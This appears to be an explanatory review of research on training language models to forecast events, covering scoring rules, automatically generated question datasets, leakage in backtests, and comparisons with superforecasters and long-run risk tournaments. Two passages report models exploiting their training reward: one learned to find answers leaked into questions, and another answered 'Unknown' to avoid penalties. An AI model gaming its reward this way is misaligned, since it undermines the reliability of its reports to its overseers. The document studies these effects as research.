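Training with the log score and training with the Brier score produced nearly equally accurate forecasts. In the main comparison, the Brier-trained model had the lower Brier score, 0.1648 against 0.1653. When the researchers repeated both conditions with three random seeds, the log-trained models did better, averaging 0.1651 against 0.1662. The Brier-trained models still made more use of evidence that bore on the outcome, while the log-trained models were less biased and their forecasts varied less for reasons unrelated to the outcome. A developer who can average many forecasts might therefore prefer the Brier score, since averaging removes much of that random variation, while one who must act on a single forecast might prefer the log score.

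### Training the search for evidence as well

*Future-as-Label* gave its model the articles and had it forecast each event once. Ye and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Amazon trained a model that had to find its own evidence. Their system, AlphaBet, forecasts each event on several dates before it resolves. On each date, the model can search the news published so far, read articles and run calculations before it states its probabilities. Each forecast gets its own Brier score once the event resolves, so 1,028 events supplied 3,965 training examples, which helps when resolved questions are scarce.

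The researchers started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model released in July 2025. They trained it on forecasts from August 2025 to February 2026 and tested it on events from March to May 2026, which avoids the overlap in Mantic's test. Many questions had more than two possible answers, so the score is the sum of the squared errors over all the answers, as in Brier's original formula, and can reach 2. On 230 events, training lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the share of correct top choices from 41.6% to 50.5%. On a second benchmark, the score fell from 0.612 to 0.528. A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668 on the first benchmark. Using several dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

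Ye and colleagues tested whether the model had become better at searching or at judging. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained versions found and gave both sets to several models. Every model forecast better from the trained version's articles, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When the two versions read the same articles, the trained one forecast better by about 0.06. It was better by 0.035 even without articles, which suggests that part of the gain again came from a better sense of how such questions usually turn out.

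A model still needs training in how to search. The team also trained the same starting model with an earlier method, which supplies fixed articles, and then let it search during the test. The trained model made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before training, and its score of 0.765 was no better.

On the first benchmark, AlphaBet matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger general model, but fell short of the human crowd. Judging by the average log scores, the trained model typically gave the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability the crowd gave it, up from about half before training.

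### Where AI forecasters stand against people

AI systems are usually compared with superforecasters, people with some of the best records in forecasting tournaments like Tetlock's. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores both people's and AI systems' predictions of future events once the outcomes are known. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

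The superforecasters had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences between the questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those forecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their predictions, whereas superforecasters do better in teams that revise theirs. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time and plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

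Good Judgment also asks whether the AI systems merely copy the market prices they receive, citing an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. In a forum post, Dominus (2026) calculated that by 11 August no entrant had reliably beaten the price it was shown, after adjusting for the number of forecasters tested (527). Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

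In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and AI systems, all entrants forecast the same questions at the same time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026. AI systems also took second and fifth place. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months. Good Judgment pointed out in July that Metaculus's professional forecasters had led the AI systems in every one of its separate quarterly tournaments.

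Few of these successes can be credited to outcome training. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI superforecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Cassi's entry, for example, splits up the question, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. The Cup's winner, Jeffrey Liang, built his system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. Mantic beat most professional forecasters in the autumn 2025 Cup without fine-tuning any model. Companies do not publish everything they train their general models on, so some of these systems may include undisclosed outcome training.

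Foresight-v3, from the company behind *Future-as-Label*, is the clearest candidate for an outcome-trained system near the top of ForecastBench. Lightning Rod (2026) reported in July that the model ranked fourth with 67.7 points, compared with 69.3 for the superforecasters' median, and that it ran on a single graphics processor. The announcement does not explain how the company trained it.

Outcome training might also improve systems that now rely on prompting. When Mantic looked for the best combination of five forecasts, it took two from its trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The trained model was about as accurate as the others but made different mistakes, so adding it improved the average. Mantic appears to have chosen and scored the combination on the same questions, which would make the benefit look larger than it would be on new ones.

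## Writing fifty thousand questions from news articles

A model can learn from an event only if someone has written a question that the event settles, and people write too few of these questions to train a model well. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, had language models write questions from newspaper articles. The researchers kept 52,183 of about 745,000 drafts in a dataset called OpenForesight, where most questions ask for a name or a place instead of a yes or no. They used the dataset to train OpenForecaster8B, a model with eight billion parameters. On the team's own test, its forecasts scored better than those of GPT-OSS-120B, which is fifteen times as large.

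### Why market questions run short

Most resolved questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people write them by hand. Many are useless for training. Manifold, a site where users bet play money, lets anyone ask anything, including "Will I lift weights today?" Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that more than half of the questions resolved there each month had fewer than 12 forecasters. Researchers often discard questions with few forecasters, but this also removes sensible ones that resolved before many people noticed them.

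A question also has to resolve after the model's training data ends, or that data may contain the answer. Companies now release models sooner after their training data ends and replace them faster, which leaves fewer months of usable events.

The questions are also concentrated in a few subjects. In 2024, 468 of ForecastBench's 914 Polymarket questions were about sport, and half of all its questions came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed two templates. *OpenForecaster*, a blog post by Chandak's team, reports that 81% of the questions in ProphetArena, another forecasting benchmark, are about sport. A model trained on these questions could improve a lot by learning only about sport.

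Yes-or-no questions can also reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Suppose an answerer predicts that Ukraine's parliament will confirm a new prime minister this week because it has confused Ukraine with another country. If half of such questions resolve yes, that reasoning is right half the time, and training reinforces it. If the question is instead who the prime minister will be, the same confusion almost never produces the right name. Scoring probabilities doesn't remove the problem, because an 80% forecast still scores better when the event happens, even if the reasoning behind it was wrong. The luck averages out over many questions, but the developers don't have enough of them.

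### From article to question

The team started with 248,321 English-language articles published by Forbes, CNN, the Hindustan Times, Deutsche Welle and the Irish Times between June 2023 and April 2025. The language model DeepSeek-v3 wrote three questions from each article. A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, checked the questions, chose the best one from each article and edited out hints.

In one example from Chandak and colleagues, which the pipeline made from a Guardian live blog of 17 July 2025, the question is who will become Ukraine's new prime minister by that date. The only background given is that parliament is due to vote. Under the resolution criteria, the source is parliament's official announcement and the answer must be a full name. The recorded answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. The answerer has to supply a name and the probability that it is correct. A small language model then compares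 this name with the recorded one, so that "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" count as the same person.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Drafts | 744,963 |
| Judged valid | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| After removing leaked answers | 150,500 |
| After removing numerical answers | 62,279 |
| Resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

Most invalid drafts failed because the article did not clearly settle the answer. To check the final set, the researchers gave Qwen3-32B the questions and their source articles, and it produced the recorded answer 95% of the time. The training set cost about $2,200 to make, or roughly four cents a question.

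### Answers hidden in the questions

More than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer, although the instructions forbade it. For instance, the resolution criteria might require a full name and use the winner's name as an example of the format. Llama-4-Maverick rewrote or rejected about 90% of these questions, and a plain text search caught the rest.

To measure the effect, the team trained Qwen3-8B on three versions of the data. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. The researchers suspect that it learned to look for the answer in the question, which doesn't help when the answer isn't there. Training on 30,000 questions without the leaked answers improved it, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved it more. The 2026 conference version of the study, retitled *Curating the Future*, attributes the data's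 usefulness to this careful selection.

A text search cannot catch a clue that avoids the answer's exact words. One validation question was who would give Harvard a week to hand over records on its exchange visitors, and its background included the fact that the US Secretary of State issues such orders. Before training, the model answered Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, with 95% confidence, because the news articles it had received were about her. Late in training, it used the clue and correctly answered Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, with 70% confidence. The study lists this as an improvement, and the model had read the question more carefully. But it would not have had that clue if someone had asked in June who would next put pressure on Harvard.

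### Other ways the future leaks into a test

Researchers usually test forecasters on events that have already happened, because waiting for new ones takes months. Paleka and colleagues found that in this method, called backtesting, outcomes can leak to the forecaster in several ways.

The choice of question sometimes reveals the answer. If a researcher in 2025 already knows whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, if a test contains only questions that had resolved by January 2024, the answer to whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier test set and 10% in another had this fault.

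News reports also bias the questions, since they mostly cover things that happened. One earlier set included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask that unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from this set, without giving it any news. On questions with four options, it chose correctly up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they rebuilt the set with newer models and better instructions, the small model still scored 55%.

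Asking for a name makes this kind of guessing harder, but some of the bias remains. The question about Ukraine presupposes that parliament will confirm somebody by 17 July, but a real forecaster in June would have had to allow for a postponed vote. An answerer trained on such questions never loses reward for assuming that scheduled events happen on time, which is the mistake the rater made about the bridge.

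Search engines also leak later information, even when the user sets a date limit. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. Chandak and colleagues instead used a frozen archive and showed the answerer only articles published at least a month before the question's resolution date. This works if the resolution date is right, but for about 30% of candidate test questions, the pipeline's date was more than a month off from the one a later search found, often because newspapers had reported the event late. The team corrected the dates in the test set but not in the training set, where doing so would have cost too much. Some articles used in training may therefore have contained the answer.

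A model's training data may also extend past its stated cutoff. When Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that it had no record of a meeting, in line with its official cutoff of October 2023. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it answered with the correct date, 15 November. They concede that the date could have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Qwen3 has no official cutoff, so its training data may include some of the outcomes in OpenForesight. The final test avoids this problem because all its events took place after Qwen3's release in April 2025.

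Two more difficulties affect both training and testing. One is that many questions depend on the same event, such as the 2024 American election. An honest forecaster writing in September 2024 would average over both possible winners, while a reckless one would assume a winner and forecast everything else accordingly. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a series of coin flips, in which a hidden fair coin decides whether each flip has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. Always saying 50% earns a log score of −0.69 per flip. Always saying two-thirds earns −0.64 if the hidden coin favours heads and −0.87 if it doesn't, which is worse on average but better half the time. A model may therefore rank first because of one lucky guess. In training, a model can earn reward on thousands of questions at once for assumptions that happened to hold in 2024.

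The other difficulty is that some outcomes are recorded incorrectly. *Future-as-Label* treats a resolver's mistakes as harmless noise, but a model trained with a proper score learns the probability of what the resolver records, which may differ from what happened. If the resolver reverses one yes-or-no outcome in twenty, it will record an event with a 1% chance as having happened 5.9% of the time, and the model will learn to forecast 5.9%. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% from an earlier project, also involving Paleka, that resolved questions through automated search.

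### Rewarding an open answer

Nobody can list every possible name in advance, so Chandak and colleagues asked for one answer and a confidence q. The score is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. Higher is better, and an answer given with zero confidence always scores 0. They call this the Brier score, although it is the same formula as the reward that Damani and colleagues built from a point for correctness and a Brier penalty. The team compared it with a reward for accuracy alone and with the sum of the two:

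| Answer and stated confidence | Accuracy reward | Brier reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% | 1 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| Right, 5% | 1 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| "Unknown", 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 5% | 0 | −0.0025 | −0.0025 |
| Wrong, 90% | 0 | −0.81 | −0.81 |

The accuracy reward ignores confidence, and the model trained on it ended with a negative Brier score, worse than if it had given every answer zero confidence. The Brier reward improved both accuracy and the Brier score, but the model learned to answer "Unknown", with confidence near zero, to about 40% of the questions.

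In theory, the model should have guessed, because a guess with an honestly stated chance p of being right scores p² on average, which is always above zero. But for a 5% guess the average is only 0.0025, an advantage that may be too small to affect training much. The algorithm compares eight attempts at each question. If each guess has an independent 5% chance of being right, all eight fail about two-thirds of the time. Whenever every guess in a group fails, an attempt that says "Unknown" gets the best score. When a guess succeeds, it scores only 0.10 more than "Unknown".

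Adding the point for accuracy raises that lead to 1.10 and the average reward for an honest guess to p + p². The extra point does not depend on the stated confidence, so the best policy is still to give the likeliest answer and state its true chance, but the incentive to guess is much stronger. With the combined reward, the model answered "Unknown" to about 4% of the questions, became more accurate and had an equally good Brier score.

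Answering "Unknown" can help a user more than giving a name with a 5% chance of being right. But a model that stops guessing during training gets no feedback on which guesses would have been right.

The formula still records only one candidate. If an answerer thinks two people each have a 40% chance of becoming prime minister, it can name only one, and the score treats its probability for the other as zero. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest collecting several guesses in future work.

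### The test on 302 questions

For the final test, the team used articles from May to August 2025 in five outlets, including Al Jazeera and Fox News, that had not supplied training questions. It began with 1,000 questions and kept 302 after removing those that a model with web search could not answer, those whose outcome had become known too early, and those that failed a manual check.

OpenForecaster8B answered 33% of the questions correctly. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B and was more accurate than Qwen3-235B, but less accurate than some other large models. When asked what name the new pope would take, it answered Pius with 10% confidence, but he chose Leo XIV.

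On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, GPT-OSS-120B clearly outperformed OpenForecaster8B, which still beat several larger models. Part of OpenForecaster8B's advantage on the main test may therefore come from practice with open questions. Another experiment supports this. Training on 20,000 open questions raised the Brier score on open validation questions from −0.009 to 0.086, while training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. But the model trained on open questions alone did not improve on the Metaculus questions, so the researchers added 2,000 yes-or-no questions to the final training set.

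The team also tested whether the model's forecasts for events up to 2028 were consistent with one another. For example, the chance that two events both happen cannot exceed the chance of either one. In the detailed results, inconsistencies fell by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, but the main text gives reductions of 44% and 19%. Forecasts for an event and its opposite became 46% and 37% less consistent on the two measures.

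### Better calibration on ordinary questions

Training on news questions also improved the model's calibration on three tests that involve no forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), and MMLU-Pro (questions on many academic subjects). The researchers suggest that developers could use the better-calibrated confidence to reduce false statements, for instance by replacing any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know".

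The better calibration may come more from the reward than from the news. Damani and colleagues used the same formula on questions with existing answers and also found better calibration on other tasks, including SimpleQA and GPQA. Training on right-or-wrong rewards instead made calibration on those tasks worse than before training. They suggest that the model may have learned to reason about its uncertainty in words, or that adjusting its confidence as its answers improved made the skill more robust. Chandak and colleagues did not train a comparison model on ordinary questions, so their experiment cannot show how much the forecasting contributed.

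Some of the gain may also come from the model becoming more cautious. In one example from the study, the model had to name the country that would face a new 25% American tariff in July 2025 (the answer was India). It was wrong before training and at both later checkpoints, but its confidence fell from 85% to 60% and then to 30%. A model that has failed on most of its training questions could learn to lower its confidence everywhere, which would improve its calibration on any test where it used to be overconfident. This would help users, but the model would know no more about science or trivia than before.

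### What the filter selects

OpenForesight includes only questions with a short, definite answer printed in a newspaper. The question-writing model was instructed to focus on who, what, when and where, and to write questions whose only correct answer was one to three words long and appeared in the article. As a result, nearly 45% of the answers are people's names and 20% are locations.

A reader of the Guardian's live blog might have wanted to know why Ukraine was changing its prime minister, whether the new one would govern better than the old one would have, or whether parliament was right to confirm her. The filter would reject all three questions. The first needs an explanation, the second compares the new government with one that never existed, and the third depends on the reader's values. The filter would also exclude questions about anything ministers agreed in private that no newspaper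 reported. A looser filter could accept an official's explanation of the change, but training would then reward answers that match the official's account, which brings back the human judgment that outcome training is supposed to replace.

Even some of the remaining answers are not outcomes. One of the study's sample questions is which country will host the COP30 climate summit in November 2025. The answer, Brazil, comes from a Deutsche Welle article published no later than April 2025, when the training articles end, so it can only have reported a plan. The team's rules for the final test would have excluded this question because plans can change.

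Each question costs four cents, so the team could easily produce more, which would solve some of these problems. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, kept improving as the researchers trained it on larger portions of OpenForesight. Using more newspapers would also correct the balance of subjects, since Forbes and the Hindustan Times supplied three-quarters of the articles. The team discarded 88,221 questions because they had numerical answers, but it could keep them by using a score that rewards close estimates. Writing questions before the events, as the *FutureWorld* system does, would allow the dataset to include things that might have happened but didn't.

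But a set ten times as large, made the same way, would contain ten times as many names and still no explanations or values. It would contain less independent evidence than its size suggests, because questions from the same two years depend on many of the same elections and wars. It also couldn't include questions that take decades to resolve.

The best argument for training on such a narrow selection is that the skill may carry over to other kinds of questions. An answerer that forecasts bridge openings well probably has to learn that late bearings cause delays, even if nobody asks it for a cause. But it could instead learn only that certain words in a contractor's notice tend to precede a late opening, and it would score just as well until that pattern changed. The gains in calibration on other tests don't show which of these happens. SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro cover other subjects,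 but their questions also have definite answers that are already recorded, so gains on them are weak evidence about explanations, and weaker evidence about facts that nobody observes.

Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that relying on news skews the questions, and that some events, such as scientific breakthroughs, are reported late, which makes their outcomes easier to predict than they should be. They expect late reporting to equally affect all the models they compared. They also left out long written forecasts because they did not know how to grade them. Yet a government that asks an analyst about Ukraine usually wants several pages on what the new cabinet is likely to do and why. A grader could later check the names and dates in those pages against the news, but would have to judge the reasoning herself.

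## Questions that resolve decades later or never

Writing more questions doesn't make the distant ones resolve sooner. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 people estimated the chances that war, disease, AI or something else would kill much or all of humanity by 2100. Nobody can score those forecasts for decades, so the organisers paid participants for predicting what the others would say. This gives forecasters a reason to work hard, but it again rewards matching human beliefs rather than outcomes.

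### A tournament about the year 2100

Philip Tetlock, the economist Ezra Karger and their colleagues ran a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. Their call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, set horizons of under three years, ten years, and thirty years or more. Participants answered up to 172 questions, argued about them in teams and revised their forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for explanations that persuaded others.

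For this tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, and few people changed their minds. The experts were not typical of their fields. About 42% had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that gives existential risk high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

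*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because the risk of an embarrassing score was so remote. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-run but not short-run forecasts, and they overestimated how worried the others were. Their long-run forecasts could also reflect an honest belief that the danger will come late.

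Waiting will do little to settle the disagreement between the experts, who put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the superforecasters, who put it at 9%. Spread evenly over 78 years, those forecasts come to about 0.29% and 0.12% a year. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 97% likely on the experts' view and 99% likely on the superforecasters', so it would hardly favour either group. Even reaching 2100 without one would favour the superforecasters only slightly, since they gave that outcome 91% and the experts gave it 80%.

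Questions about human extinction are even worse to train on. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to record it, so every such question that anyone resolves will resolve no. An AI rewarded for matching those outcomes would learn to answer 0%, whatever the real risk.

### The first 38 answers

By 2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant.

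Both groups underestimated progress in AI. These are the average probabilities that they gave to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

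The experts, who were also more afraid of AI, did better than the superforecasters on these four questions but worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts had expected faster progress in both fields, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate, so looking only at the four AI questions would favor them.

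The institute also checked whether the participants who did best on the resolved questions tended to give higher or lower estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and the long-run risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. An answerer trained on such questions could earn a good reward by learning that little changes in two or three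 years. That lesson is dangerous over 78 years, because a risk of 0.29% a year adds up to 20%.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

For questions about the years after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, a method that Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed for questions that nobody can resolve. The basic version works like this:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two groups that cannot communicate.
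2. Each forecaster estimates some quantity, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century.
3. The organiser finds the median estimate in each group.
4. The organiser pays each forecaster according to the squared distance between her estimate and the other group's median. The closer she is, the more she earns.

The payment does not depend on the outcome. The method relies on each forecaster expecting the others to be careful, because the best way to predict careful people's answers is to work out the answer carefully too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as the Schelling point, the answer that people who cannot talk to each other expect each other to choose.

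Other answers can be just as stable. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if their estimates of pandemic deaths match. They can write 0 without thinking, find 100 million through a quick search, or arrive at 500 million through serious modelling. If all three give the same one of these figures, none of them gains by changing it.

To rule out the lazy answers, the researchers assume that Anna always does the work, that Bob and Charlie know somebody does, and that everyone who does the work expects the others to reach the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too. But 500 million is then stable because careful people agree on it, and they would agree just as firmly if they all relied on the same faulty model.

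The same gap appears in the researchers' formal argument. Each forecaster receives a signal equal to the truth plus an error of her own, and the errors average out across the group. Her best guess of the truth is therefore also her best guess of the average forecast, so she reports it. If everyone's signal also contains the same error b, her forecast f and the average forecast f̄ both shift by b. The penalty (f − f̄)² does not change, so everyone receives the same prize as before, even though the average forecast is now wrong by b.

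A forecaster may also score best by ignoring what only she knows. If only one forecaster had seen the contractor's notice about the late bearings, she would do best to forecast 95% for the bridge, like everyone who had read the county's announcement. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team independently has a 10% chance of finding the notice, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This helps with documents that anyone might find, but less with an unusual argument that a forecaster expects the others to reject. Karger and colleagues also suggest keeping the teams anonymous, to discourage friends on opposite teams from agreeing on answers.

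### How reciprocal scoring performed

The researchers needed questions that do resolve to test the method, so in early June 2021 they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid cases, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. In one group, $100 prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes. In another, the prizes went to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, a lottery decided the winners.

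| Group | People | Error of central estimates | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters, scored on outcomes | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The figures are medians, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, and lower is better. On central estimates, the two competing groups were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.40), and both beat the lottery group. The group scored on outcomes did slightly better on the other measure (p = 0.03), which adds up the squared distances between the result and each of the forecaster's five stated percentiles. That measure is not a proper score for percentiles, because it favours narrow ranges. The group scored on outcomes typically stated narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions,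 so its lead may be little evidence of better forecasting.

The experiment shows that people try about as hard, and do about as well, when their target is a skilled panel's forecast. But the panel was good at these questions, which all resolved within four weeks and had published data to go on, and nobody knows whether any panel is good at questions about 2100.

In a second study, 22 experienced forecasters in two teams estimated how many Americans would die of Covid in 2020, both as things stood and under each of 13 policies. An ordinary conditional forecast could have misled them because governments may order people to wear masks when deaths are rising, so mask orders could be associated with high mortality even if masks save lives. The researchers therefore told the forecasters to assume that each policy started immediately and everything else stayed the same. A comparison between deaths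 with and without a policy can never resolve, because only one of the two outcomes happens.

The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their forecast of deaths without any new policy did resolve, and it was far too low. In August, the median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. The ranking could still be sound, since a forecaster can misjudge the total but know which measures work best. Later research supported parts of the ranking but found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that their version of the policy was stricter than most real ones.

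The researchers also asked the forecasters whether they had been honest. Of the 19 who completed the survey, seven said they had sometimes reported something that differed from their exact belief, by about 15% on average.

In the 2022 tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and predicted other people's separately, so they could disagree with the crowd without losing money. Those who predicted others best also gave lower estimates of every risk. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events, this supports the lower estimates. But superforecasters outscored the experts mainly by better predicting other superforecasters, and were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Many had discussed forecasts with each other for years and may simply have known each other's opinions.

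An AI developer could use the same method by rewarding an answerer for matching the answers of a skilled panel. The target would then be a belief, as with market prices, though perhaps a well-informed one. Using other AI models as the panel would be cheaper but probably worse, because two copies of the same model will make the same mistake without communicating, and both would receive the full reward for it.

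### The longest horizon that past events can teach

Developers who train on past events get their labels immediately, but a question's horizon can't be longer than the time between the information cutoff and today. GLM-4.5-Air, the model that Ye and colleagues trained to search for evidence, came out in July 2025. For that model, a question dated 1 August 2025 that resolved on 1 October 2026 has a horizon of fourteen months, which is about the longest possible so far. The training period that Ye and colleagues used allowed horizons of up to about seven months.

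Choosing an earlier cutoff does not solve this problem. Suppose the developer asks the same model, as of October 1996, whether Britain will vote to leave the European Union within thirty years, and hides every article published after that date. The model's original training text covers the 2016 referendum, so the model can answer from memory.

A developer who wanted to train today's best model on the outcomes of ten-year questions would have to wait until 2036, when the model would be ten years out of date. Some questions about whether something will happen by 2050 have already resolved, but she can't use those either, because nearly all of them resolved yes, as the question about civil war in Sudan did. A model trained on them would learn that dramatic predictions usually come true.

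### Training a model on old text only

A developer could instead train a new model on text published before October 1996 and ask it about the next thirty years. This is the only substitute for waiting that checks long-range forecasts against what happened. The training data would have to be screened carefully for later text, because a 1980 book with a 2005 preface could reveal some of the answers. The model would also have less text to learn from than a modern one, so its failures might be due more to limited training data than to the difficulty of the questions.

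Even with perfect data, the model could earn its reward with wrong answers, because there has been only one history. No country used a nuclear weapon in war in those thirty years, so a model that put the chance at 0% would get the best possible score, whether the true chance was 1% or 30%. Adding questions about other subjects would help less than it seems, since they share the same history. Only four separate thirty-year periods have passed since 1900, and a model would need a different cutoff for each.

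The people writing the questions would also know how things turned out, so they might forget to ask about the many inventions people expected in 1996 and never got.

### Using early signs of the outcome

It takes fifty years to find out whether a bridge's new bearings will last that long, but an engineer can measure their wear after one year. This measurement is useful because records of bearings that have already worn out show how early wear relates to later failure. A question-answering AI could learn to forecast the first-year wear and then use that relationship to estimate whether the bearings will last fifty years.

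The tournament's organisers looked for similar signs of existential risk, such as spending on the largest AI experiments. Avital Morris and the institute's staff admitted in a post about plans for the next tournament that many of these questions had not worked. Experts and superforecasters disagreed strongly about 2100 but expected the same short-run results, so those results could not show which side was right.

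The Mathematical Olympiad did separate the experts from the superforecasters. The experts had given the gold medal nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it, so the result favours the experts' view of AI progress. How much it should change estimates of extinction risk depends on how much more likely such progress is in a world heading for extinction than in one that is not. If it is twice as likely, the odds of extinction double, which moves an expert from 6% to 11% and a superforecaster from 1% to 2%. Both are then more worried, and they are further apart than before. But the factor of two is a guess, and there are no records of other worlds to check it against. A question-answering AI could therefore forecast every early sign correctly, badly misjudge what those signs imply about extinction, and lose no reward.

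Some early signs are also matters of opinion. One question due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, so the forecasts will be scored against his judgment. Experts put the chance at 9% and superforecasters at 1%.

The institute has since tried to choose better signs by asking people which ones would change their minds. It brought together 22 people to look for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most shift their beliefs about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. Some of them put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and others at about 0.12%. This method identifies evidence that people would find persuasive, but that evidence could still lead them to a false belief.

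Instead of using early signs, a developer could reward a model's current forecast for 2100 by how close it is to the forecast the model makes in 2030, when more will be known. This shortens the wait to a few years. But the later forecast is still a prediction rather than an outcome, and a model that never changed its forecast would get a perfect score.

### Checking that forecasts agree with one another

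Forecasts can be checked for consistency without waiting for the outcome. The chance that the bearings fail within ten years cannot exceed the chance that they fail within fifty, and the chances that they do and do not last fifty years must add up to 100%. One participant in the tournament recalled teammates who broke the first rule by giving events a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

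Paleka and colleagues have developed consistency checks for language models' forecasts. One of their measures of an inconsistency is the risk-free profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the bearings will last fifty years and a 50% chance that they will not. A trader could sell the model a $1 contract on each outcome for a total of $1.20 and would have to pay out exactly $1 in fifty years, so the 20-cent profit is certain today. The team found that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores, though it could compare the two only on questions that had already resolved.

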